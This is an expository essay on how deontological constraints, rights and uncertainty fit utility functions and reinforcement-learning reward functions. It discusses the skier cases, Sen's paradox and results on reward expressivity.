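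Suppose each act of torture has a value of −*v*. If a woman tortures one person to stop a man from torturing two, her account falls by *v*. If she refuses, his account falls by 2*v* and hers doesn't change. (She may have to warn him or try to dissuade him, and if she doesn't, her account falls by less than *v*.) She can agree that two acts of torture are worse than one and still refuse.

Schuessler thinks this avoids the accusation that deontologists care too much about their own purity. The woman keeps to her own account because she thinks separate accounts are the best system, just as a manager can do her job without caring about her bonus. On his view, the system expresses human freedom and dignity so well that no reduction in violations could justify abandoning it. He says a strict deontologist would refuse to abandon it even if an evil emperor were going to torture everyone unless humanity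 adopted a single shared account.

This explains constraints differently from agent-relative value, but the utility function looks very similar. Leaving aside warnings and the like, the woman maximises −*v* × (her own acts of torture), and the man maximises −*v* × (his). The main difference from Abe's function is that other people's violations count for nothing, rather than a tenth as much as one's own. Abe would break a promise to stop eleven other people from breaking theirs, but someone with a separate account would not break one to stop a million.

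### A function for each moment

Even with his own utility function, Abe will break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow. Many deontologists would forbid this, just as they would forbid a woman to kill one person now to stop herself from killing five later. Dougherty points out that such a constraint must be relative to the time as well as the agent.

Suppose Kate assigns a utility of −10 to each promise she breaks today and −1 to every other broken promise, including her own on other days. She won't break a promise today to avoid breaking five next week, because −5 is better than −10. But "today" refers to a different date each day, so her utility function changes daily.

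This can ruin her plans. On Monday, Kate learns that if she breaks a promise on Tuesday, she will avoid breaking two on Wednesday. Her numbers are as follows:

| | Monday's function | Tuesday's function | Wednesday's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break one on Tuesday | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Break two on Wednesday | −2 | −2 | −20 |

On Monday she plans to break Tuesday's promise. On Tuesday she changes her mind and keeps it. On Wednesday she breaks the other two promises and wishes she had followed the plan. She learns nothing new over the three days, and each day's utility function is consistent by itself.

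Schuessler denies that conflicts like this arise for torture. A morally responsible person can refrain from torturing anyone both today and tomorrow, so she never has to trade one act of torture for another. If she is going to torture people because of a psychosis, or because a mad scientist controls her, she won't be accountable for it, and it won't appear in her account.

This reply is less convincing for promises. Kate may have made all three promises in good faith and then found that her van has only enough fuel for either Tuesday's trip or both of Wednesday's. She is fully responsible on all three days, but no effort of will can give her enough fuel for all three trips.

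Hammerton argues in his doctoral thesis, *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (2017), that cases involving both agents and times leave deontologists with three unattractive possibilities. Their theory may be a form of agent-relative consequentialism. It may fail to single out an act where common sense does. Or it may include a counterintuitive principle against adding harms together.

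### When everyone keeps to the constraint

Separate functions can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose Abe and Bert have each promised to make five deliveries tomorrow, but both vans have broken down. Abe has a spare part that fits only Bert's van, and Bert has one that fits only Abe's, but each has promised his part to somebody else. If Abe breaks that promise and gives Bert the part, Bert can make all five deliveries. Bert can do the same for Abe.

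Each man gives −10 to every promise he breaks himself, including deliveries he can't make, and −1 to every promise the other breaks:

| | Bert keeps his promise about the part | Bert breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise about the part | Abe −55, Bert −55 | Abe −6, Bert −60 |
| Abe breaks it | Abe −60, Bert −6 | Abe −11, Bert −11 |

If Abe breaks his promise about the parts, he loses 10 for his own breach and gains 5 because Bert can make his deliveries. That is a net loss of 5 whatever Bert does, and the same is true for Bert. So both keep their promises about the parts, and each ends up with −55, when each would have had −11 if both had broken them. By respecting the constraint, they break ten promises between them instead of two.

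Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, discusses a problem that can arise for any theory that gives people different aims. Common-sense morality, for example, tells parents to put their own children first, but if every parent does so, all the children may do worse than they would have under some other policy. The problem can't arise for act-consequentialists with a shared ranking, since what serves one person's aim serves everybody's.

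Semrau and Forcehimes, in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, treat this as a reason to reject a theory. They think a theory is wrong if everyone could have more reason to prefer the world in which they all act wrongly. If the numbers in the table measure reasons for preference, Abe and Bert's theory fails this test. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that agent-relative consequentialists can adapt Parfit's solution, which was to revise common-sense morality in these cases so that people do what best achieves everyone's aims together, at least if enough others will do their part.

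Abe still has a utility function despite this problem. His preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and he does as well as he can given what Bert does. But if he accepts Parfit's revision, his numbers have to change. He might subtract another 10 for taking Bert's help without returning it. If he expected Bert to break his promise, Abe would then break his own, since keeping it would score −16 and breaking it −11. If he expected Bert to keep his promise, Abe would still keep his own, since keeping it would score −55 and breaking it −60. The two men would therefore need some assurance about each other before they gave up the parts.

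### Rights in a social ranking

So far, each function has represented one person's values. We might also want a single ranking of outcomes for a whole society that takes account of everyone's preferences and leaves each person free to decide certain private matters. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen proved that this can be impossible even if we ask for very little freedom.

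His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads the book, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, but would rather read it himself than let it go unread.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
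|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

It seems to be Prude's own business whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he would rather nobody did, so "nobody" should rank above "Prude". Likewise, it is Lewd's business whether he reads it or nobody does, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd" should rank above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher, so "Prude" should rank above "Lewd". This ranking is circular, so no social utility function can represent it.

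The general theorem uses three conditions. The method of ranking must work whatever preferences people have, it must obey the Pareto principle, and there must be at least two people who each get to decide how society ranks at least one pair of outcomes. Sen calls the last condition minimal liberalism. Suppose that one person decides between *x* and *y*, and another decides between *z* and *w*. If the first person's order is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second person's is *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, then *x* ranks above *y* and *z* above *w*, because those are the preferences of the people who decide. If everybody else also prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, the Pareto principle puts *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*. So *x* is above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*. (If the two pairs have an outcome in common, the proof is like the one about the book.)

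Nozick answers that people exercise their rights by fixing certain features of the world, and that any social ranking of outcomes applies only to the choices that remain. The rights themselves don't rank outcomes. If Prude has a right not to read the book and exercises it, "Prude reads it" is no longer available, however highly society might have ranked it.

Later writers developed this idea using game forms. A game form lists the acts open to each person and the outcome of every combination of acts, but not anyone's preferences. For example, your right to choose your own shirt means that you may put on any shirt you own, not that society must rank outcomes as you do whenever they differ only in what you are wearing.

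In a version of a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants to match Bob, and Bob wants to differ from Ann. Suppose each person's preferences determine how society ranks outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt. Both in white then ranks above Ann in blue and Bob in white, because Ann wants to match, and that outcome ranks above both in blue, because Bob wants to differ. For the same reasons, both in blue ranks above Ann in white and Bob in blue, which ranks above both in white, so the ranking is circular. This happens even without the Pareto principle. With a game form, Ann and Bob each choose their own shirt, and any resulting outcome is compatible with both their rights.

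Game forms don't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle, however. Suppose that Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book, and each may read it or not. Prude would rather not read his copy, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read his. So Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. They are in the same position as Abe and Bert with their vans. They could agree to that, but then somebody would have to make sure that Prude was really reading and that Lewd wasn't reading in secret.

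## Constraints when the facts are uncertain

A constraint like Abe's covers acts of a certain kind, but people often don't know whether an act is of that kind. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives an example. You have tickets to this afternoon's big game, but you vaguely remember promising your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house today, and you can't reach her to ask. You ought to go to Petunia's if you promised, and you may go to the game if you didn't, but knowing this doesn't help you decide.

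Philosophers distinguish what a person objectively ought to do, given all the facts, from what she subjectively ought to do, given her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Objectively, she ought to give him the cure, so drug A is certain to be objectively wrong. But drug A is obviously what she subjectively ought to give him. She therefore shouldn't simply choose the act most likely to be objectively right, because B and C each have an even chance of being right and A has none.

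In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar (2019) distinguishes two ways to account for probabilities. Jill could minimise expected wrongness, in which case giving drug A, which is certain to be slightly wrong, is better than taking an even chance of doing something terribly wrong. Or she could apply the probabilities directly to the reasons that make acts right or wrong, such as John's death and his discomfort. Either way, she needs to know how much worse one thing is than another, and verdicts about cases with known facts don't settle that.

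### One skier and three rules

Smith and Jackson raise the problem for constraints with an example about skiers. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him dead. On your moral theory, you ought to shoot him if he is trying to kill them, but you must not if he is innocent and simply hasn't noticed the danger. You don't know which he is. (Huemer points out that many absolutists would let you shoot him either way, so he prefers the example of punishing the innocent.)

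One rule multiplies a finite penalty by the probability of a violation. Suppose each life you save has a utility of 1, killing an innocent skier has a utility of −*W*, and killing a guilty one has a utility of 0. With ten lives at stake, any *W* above 10 gives the right verdict when you know the facts. When you don't, the exact size of *W* matters, as with Abe's penalty. If the chance that the skier is innocent is *p*, the expected utility of shooting is 10 − *pW*, so under this rule you should shoot when *p* is less than 10/*W*. That limit is 50 per cent if *W* is 20, 10 per cent if *W* is 100, and 1 per cent if *W* is 1,000.

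Another rule allows you to shoot if the chance that he is innocent is no more than, say, 10 per cent and enough lives are at stake. Above that threshold, the rule forbids shooting, however many people you could save.

You could also treat imposing the risk as a violation in itself. It is then wrong to shoot someone who might be innocent, even if he turns out to be guilty. The following table compares the three rules, using a penalty of 100 and a ban on imposing any risk at all:

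| | 6% chance he is innocent, ten lives at stake | 20% chance, ten lives | 20% chance, a thousand lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | shoot (+4) | don't shoot (−10) | shoot (+980) |
| Threshold of 10% | shoot | don't shoot | don't shoot |
| Ban on any risk | don't shoot | don't shoot | don't shoot |

Banning every risk leads to paralysis, as it did for the absolutist who couldn't drive to the pharmacy. A more moderate version bans only serious risks, such as those above 10 per cent. It gives the same verdicts as the threshold in all these cases, but its reason is that taking such a risk already wrongs the skier.

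### Why a threshold does not fit expected utility

Expected utility is linear in probability. Raising the chance that the skier is innocent from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the expected utility of shooting by the same amount as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. But if shooting is wrong whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent, only the first increase changes whether shooting is permissible.

A threshold therefore violates independence. Suppose you would rather shoot a skier who has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent than hold your fire. Now suppose that, whichever you choose, a fair coin flip decides whether you do that or a third act, which has a 16 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. The total chance of killing an innocent person is 3 + 8 = 11 per cent if you choose to shoot and 8 per cent if you choose to hold your fire. Only the second is within the limit, so you now prefer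 to hold your fire, although both options were mixed with the same act.

Continuity usually fails too, because shooting goes from better than holding fire to worse as the risk passes 10 per cent, without the two ever being equally good. But the failure of independence is more damaging, because Hausner's vectors require independence but not continuity. They can represent the preferences of an absolutist who always minimises the chance of killing, since she violates only continuity, but not those of someone with a threshold.

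We can avoid this for a ban on serious risks by making the risk part of the outcome. We might give a utility of minus one million to every outcome in which you shot someone who had more than a 10 per cent chance of being innocent, whether or not he was. We can then calculate expected utility in the usual way. But combining prospects changes how much risk each contains, so many of the combinations that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires are impossible, as they were for fair lotteries.

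### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson's objection to thresholds adds a second skier, on a different path and about to kill a different group of ten. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot either one. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 0.1164. That is above the threshold, so it seems you may not shoot both.

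It is sometimes reasonable to permit either of two acts but not both. In one of Huemer's cases, a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both will set it off, so she may cut one only if she does not cut the other. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on what the other does. Huemer's principle is that if you may do each of two acts whether or not you do the other, you may do both.

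Thresholds have the opposite effect on goods that take absolute priority. Suppose a donor thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for the poor, but ignores chances below some threshold. Two struggling artists each need $10,000. With the money, each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece would be just below the threshold. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But together the two gifts raise the chance of at least one masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor ought to make both.

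A finite penalty avoids these conflicts. With a penalty of 100, shooting one skier has an expected utility of 10 − 6 = 4, and shooting both has an expected utility of 20 − 12 = 8. The penalty depends on the expected number of innocent people you kill, which for both shots is the sum of the numbers for each, 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12.

We could keep the threshold and apply it to everything a person does, so that shooting the first skier uses up part of an allowance of risk. Huemer replies that hardly any criminal justice system could then continue. Even if each defendant had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, the chance that a court had convicted at least one innocent person would pass the 10 per cent limit after 1,054 convictions. Giving each juror a separate allowance doesn't help much. A juror who had once convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might need stronger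 evidence in the next trial than the juror beside him.

### What each person can object to

Another reply is that nobody in the skier case faces a risk of 11.64 per cent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch make this reply to Smith and Jackson in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008). They base constraints on the status of individual people, not of groups. Each skier can object to his own 6 per cent chance of being innocent and getting killed. If that chance is low enough to make shooting either skier permissible, neither has a further complaint when you shoot both.

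This is an attractive account of why the two risks don't add up, but it only covers risks to different people. Huemer points out that two acts might each expose the *same* person to a risk just below the threshold. That person could then object to the pair of acts, but not to either act alone.

Huemer also describes Joe, a soldier who is fighting a just war and can end it in any of three ways. Each would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may or may not be a combatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, who are either all combatants or all innocent. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

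| | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the only absolute limit is that nobody may face a risk above 10 per cent, Joe may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother, which is absurd. A defender of individual claims could add a principle about the number of victims, but it would have to combine the risks to different people. The reply to Smith and Jackson depended on not combining them.

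### Where the limit comes from

Thresholds also seem arbitrary. It is hard to believe that you may go to the game if there is a 27 per cent chance that you promised to help Petunia, but not if the chance is 28 per cent. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone would reject.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the same coin lands heads. The $2 ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads, but it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

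Tarsney applies this to the promise. Keeping a promise is the best thing you could do, breaking one is the worst, and if you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5:

| | You promised | You didn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | promise kept (best) | 5 |
| Go to the game | promise broken (worst) | 20 |

If the chance that you promised is exactly 50 per cent, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being worth at least 20. Painting dominates because it is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 per cent chance of that, and only painting can give you the best result. If the chance that you promised is 49 per cent, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 per cent chance. You must therefore help Petunia if the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent.

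The argument uses only the order of the four results, so an ordinal utility function is enough. Tarsney borrows infinite values for kept and broken promises from Colyvan, Cox and Steele, but he notes that plus and minus 9,001 would work equally well. The threshold can also change with the other facts. If there is a one in three chance that your team will lose, and watching them lose would be worth −10, you must help Petunia once the chance that you promised reaches 40 per cent.

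However, the limit doesn't depend on how serious the violation would be. It is the same for a white lie as for punishing an innocent person, yet hardly anyone thinks a judge may ignore a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney replies that stochastic dominance gives only a minimum requirement, and that deontologists may have other reasons to be more cautious. But he accepts that if the limit has to reflect both the probability and the seriousness of a violation, we are close to multiplying the two.

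### One bullet

Tarsney answers the problem of the two skiers by assessing each choice by itself. Deontologists forbid you to tell a lie now even if it would save you from telling five later, so he thinks they have no reason to value a series of choices as a whole. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each of them.

Smith and Jackson anticipate a move like this with a case in which you are such a good shot that you could kill both skiers with a single bullet. That looks like one act with an 11.64 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that you are still making two choices and carrying them out with one movement, as you would be if you pressed a single button that both told a friend a white lie and stole money for charity.

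But if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, you have just one choice, and it is above the limit. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. It also violates Sen's condition α, because removing two alternatives turns a permissible act into a forbidden one. No utility function can match these verdicts unless outcomes include what else you could have done.

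Tarsney thinks absolutists can't avoid an unwelcome result of this kind. Suppose a woman may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It seems she may do this a thousand times during her life, with different people each time. If so, she may presumably take all these risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or a master button that has the same effect, even if the master button is the only one she has. The chance that she will kill at least one innocent person is then about 99.996 per cent.

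Pressing the master button would hardly be worse if she knew that exactly ten of the thousand people were innocent, or knew their names. But then she may kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand, so absolutism is false. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the step to the case where the master button is the only button.

### Deontological decision theory

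Deontologists who aren't absolutists can use finite penalties. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) adapt decision theory to deontology by assigning infinite utilities to absolute duties and large finite ones to others. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, objects that they never argue that deontologists should accept expected utility theory, and that they overlook options, which are permissions to do less than the best.

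Lazar doubts that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility will persuade deontologists. One is that it gives the best results in the long run, but deontologists don't think good results always justify an act. Another relies on axioms such as transitivity, which an example from Frances Kamm seems to violate. If saving a drowning child would put you at great risk, you may go golfing instead. You may also miss an appointment to save the child, but you may not miss it to go golfing.

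He therefore keeps only two parts of the theory. One is that we can compare the reasons for and against an act, at least along each dimension that matters. He argues that refusing to compare them would leave us unable to act. Suppose we couldn't compare killing an innocent person with losing the natural beauty of a national park. If saving the park clearly mattered more than a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, we could raise that chance until the two were roughly equal, and so compare them after all. So even the smallest chance of killing someone would make the choice impossible to settle. But this argument works only if the two are roughly equal at some chance. Someone who believes in incomparable values could say that, as the chance rises, the choice goes straight from having a clear answer to having none.

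The other part is that we should weight reasons in proportion to their probability. Lazar argues that the verdicts of rules that ignore small chances depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A firefighter planning a controlled burn might ignore any danger with a chance below 1 per cent. She could then split a 5 per cent chance of bad weather into ten kinds, each with a chance below 1 per cent, and ignore them all. Barrington also discusses this problem. A threshold for the total chance of violating a constraint avoids it, but that kind of threshold caused trouble with the two skiers.

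Lazar also points out that changing the utilities can produce any verdict that changing how probabilities count can produce. He thinks we should change the utilities if our reason for departing from the standard calculation is moral. For example, he believes that a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if it was likely, when he fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows less respect. This is plausible, but it makes the principle less restrictive than it looks. A utility that fell sharply once the risk passed 10 per cent would work like a threshold, and the problem of the single bullet would return.

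### Options under risk

Lazar (2017), in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options*, argues that to allow for options, deontologists must change both the utilities and the rule of maximising expected utility. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, consider a rule on which you may choose less than the best if every better alternative either would require an unreasonably greater sacrifice from you or is better only because it benefits you.

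Suppose you have the last ticket for a play that you would enjoy by 10 units. A friend has an 80 per cent chance of enjoying it by 15 units and would otherwise get nothing from it, so her expected benefit is 12. Giving her the ticket is better by 2, but you would lose 10, so you may keep it if that loss is too great to require for such a small gain. If her chance of enjoying the play is only 50 per cent, her expected benefit is 7.5 and keeping the ticket is better, but only because of what you gain, so you may still give it away.

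This rule doesn't account for every permission that deontologists recognise. A trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Lazar and Graham think many deontologists would say that you may turn it but don't have to. Turning it requires no sacrifice from you, and the reason it's better isn't that it benefits you, so the rule requires you to turn it. They defend the permission not to turn it and conclude that deontologists have to move further from standard decision theory.

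Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, doubts that all moral theories can fit a single framework based on expected value. He is considering people who aren't sure which moral theory is true. One popular proposal is that they should work out an act's expected value according to each theory, multiply it by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results:

*P*(*T*₁) × EV₁(act) + *P*(*T*₂) × EV₂(act) + …

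To maximise expected value across moral theories, we need a value function for every theory. Suppose that on one theory, giving to charity goes beyond duty and saving your money is merely permissible. If we assign giving a higher value, as Oddie and Milne's theorem allows, someone who is certain of this theory would have to give. If we assign the two acts equal values, the theory has no influence on the choice. Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure of it, and 0.1 per cent sure of a form of egoism that slightly favours saving, would then have to save.

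Hedden allows that every moral theory might fit some formal framework, though one theory might need infinite values, another several value functions, and a third a rule other than maximising. That may be enough for a person who is sure of her theory and wants to know how to act when the facts are uncertain. But someone who is torn between two theories can't add up their values unless both fit the same framework. If she represents an absolute ban on killing by giving killing a value of minus infinity, the ban will outweigh every theory with only finite values, even if she thinks the ban is almost certainly false. A finite value would avoid this, but the ban would no longer be absolute.

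## Goals for agents that act over time

Abe's −10/−1 function assigns a number to a completed outcome, but someone who wants to keep his promises has to make many choices before the outcome is complete. We could express his goal by scoring the final state, by scoring each act as he performs it and adding up the scores, or by scoring the whole history at once. We could also place a requirement on his policy (his rule for choosing acts). Each method can express more goals than the one before it.

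"Leave no one hurt" is about the final state. A surgeon who cuts a patient open and stitches her up again has left no one hurt, provided she recovers. "Do not lie" is about acts, since an honest man and a liar whom nobody believed may leave the world in the same state. We can represent it by subtracting 10 for each lie. (If the final state included an accurate record of everything he said, we could penalise lies by looking only at the record, but then he could improve his score by tampering with it.)

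"Keep the promises you made" depends on the history. Staying at home on Saturday is harmless unless you told a friend on Monday that you would help her move, so the same act in the same surroundings needs a different score depending on what you said earlier. "Keep the chance of harm below one per cent" depends on every history a policy might lead to and how likely each one is. A single history can't show the chance of harm, because in it somebody either gets hurt or doesn't.

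### Rewards for states and acts

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the acts available in each state, the probability that each act leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each act in each state. "Markov" means that only the current state matters, so earlier events affect the probabilities and rewards only if the state records them. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

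*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the first reward, *r*₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test it by imagining a designer who wants an agent to perform a task and can communicate only by choosing the rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no reward function on states and acts can express.

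Their simplest example has two states and the same two acts in each. A policy is acceptable if it chooses different acts in the two states. For instance, suppose a father reads his children a story on Saturday and Sunday. Each evening, either his daughter or his son picks the story, and he thinks each should have one turn. Write the rewards, after any discounting, as follows:

| | Daughter picks | Son picks |
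|---|---|---|
| Saturday | *a* | *b* |
| Sunday | *c* | *d* |

The two fair plans score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unfair plans score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair of scores adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the fair plans can't both score higher than the unfair ones. If the fair plans are equally good and nothing beats them, the unfair plans must be just as good.

The father can solve this by remembering what happened on Saturday. We divide Sunday into two states, one in which his daughter picked the day before and one in which his son did, and give a reward of 1 for letting the other child pick. The fair plans then score 1 and the unfair plans 0. Remembering every turn soon becomes impractical, since ten evenings allow 1,024 sequences, but he only needs to know how many turns each child has had. Promises work the same way. If the state lists the promises an agent hasn't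 yet kept, a penalty for breaking one can depend on the current state alone.

Permissions can also be hard to express. Suppose the only unacceptable plan is to let the son pick both times. If the other three plans must be equally good, then *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, so the unacceptable plan is equally good too. We could instead require only that every acceptable plan score higher than the unacceptable one. A reward of 1 whenever the daughter picks meets this requirement, but a father who maximises it will never give his son a turn.

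Memory doesn't help when two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state he never reaches. Suppose two officials are never offered a bribe, but one of them would accept it. If their histories are identical, no function of rewards or histories can rank the honest official higher. Someone who cares whether a friend *would* betray her, even if he never gets the chance, has a preference about his policy.

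To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three acts. In nearly all the settings they tested, no reward function fitted some of the sets, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also give an efficient method that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or shows that there isn't one. The designer has to know the environment, though, because a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

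### When rewards are enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a sum of rewards can represent. They start with preferences between prospects whose outcomes are histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility function *u* over histories, and we can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far:

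reward = *u*(history including this step) − *u*(history before this step)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

For the reward to depend only on the current step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal *γ*-indifference. Let *t* be a step, and let *A* and *B* be two prospects for what happens afterwards. The condition amounts to

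*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

where *γ*(*t*) is between 0 and 1. A step may therefore reduce the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse their order. (The official version compares lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose numerical utilities.) With all five conditions, the utility of a step followed by a history *h* is *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*), which is a discounted sum of rewards.

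Promises violate the fifth condition. Abe would rather watch the game on Saturday than help a friend move, unless he has promised to help. Making the promise reverses his preference, so no value of *γ* fits his preferences. Recording the promise in the state solves the problem, because "helping as promised" and "helping without having promised" are then different continuations.

This solution has a problem that also arose with the fair lotteries. Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent has preferences over all sequences of observations and acts, including those the environment does not allow. If Saturday's state contains a record of Monday's promise, some of these sequences will contain the record without the promise. Abe would have to rank histories in which he keeps a promise he never made.

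Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and add memorylessness. Memorylessness requires each step either to preserve the order of everything that might follow or to make it all equally good. Rewards then become vectors that are compared lexically, and a table of numbers replaces the discount factor. An absolutist could therefore give each lie a reward of (−1, 0) and use the second position for welfare. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which someone whose attitude to risk depends on the whole history can still evaluate a plan step by step, from its present result and the value of what may follow.

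Completeness remains a substantial assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. If a judge thinks that justice and mercy sometimes can't be compared, no reward function can represent her goals, even one that takes into account everything she remembers.

### Risk and what might have happened

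A reward function may rank the right policy first and still rank the others badly. In a complicated environment, an agent may never find the best policy and have to choose between inferior ones, so *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires a reward function to rank all policies correctly. If it only had to rank one chosen policy first, a version of Shah's method would be enough for any policy that always prescribes the same act in the same state. It would give a reward of 1 for each prescribed act and 0 for any other.

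Under the stricter test, someone with several goals can combine them into one reward function only by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up. Except in special cases, this rules out giving one goal lexical priority over the others, maximising whichever goal is doing worst, and satisfying as many minimum requirements as possible.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose a woman would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In ordinary expected utility theory, we could represent this by taking the square root of her total, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But taking the square root of each reward and adding the results doesn't generally give the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all histories in the same order, their totals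 can differ only in their zero point and unit, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more.

The reason is that the value of a further gain depends on how much she already has. A gain of 4 adds 2 to the square root of her total if she has nothing, but only about 0.76 if she has 5. Including her running total in the state solves the problem, because we can then reward each gain by the amount it adds to the square root.

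Even with a running total, some attitudes to risk can't be represented by a utility function. Suppose she instead ranks policies by their expected total minus three times the variance, which measures how spread out the possible totals are. She prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. But an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so she prefers a certain 0 to that gamble. This violates independence, so she has no utility function over totals or histories.

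In an example from Bowling and colleagues, such a person receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If the penalty for variance is large enough, she takes the extra 1 only when the first payment was 0, so her total is always 1. They suggest fixing this by adding memory to the state. With memory, we can make her policy the best one by rewarding a total of exactly 1, but we still can't reproduce her full ranking of policies.

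Other goals concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate call these modal goals and give the example of an instruction to always be *able* to return to where you started. You can obey it without ever going back. A host may likewise want his guests to be free to leave, even if they all stay until midnight. In his own house, he could represent this goal with a penalty for every minute that the front door is locked. That penalty would be wrong in a house with an open back door, because the guests could still leave.

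Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. For any modal goal and any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way the goal does, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. We could add "the guests are free to leave" to the description of each state where it is true, but somebody would first have to work out which states those are. Modal goals may be worth this trouble. For example, a robot that learns in a simulation should perhaps avoid places from which it could easily get into danger, not just the danger itself, because the simulation may underestimate the risk.

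A preference for randomising, such as the doctor's for tossing a coin to allocate the kidney, also concerns the policy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent maximises expected value plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The agent then chooses each act with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the act's expected value and *β* controls how strongly the agent favours better acts. Such an agent would give two equally needy patients the same chance of getting the kidney. But it would also sometimes give the kidney to a patient who needed it far less than the other, which the doctor would never do.

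### Caps and penalties

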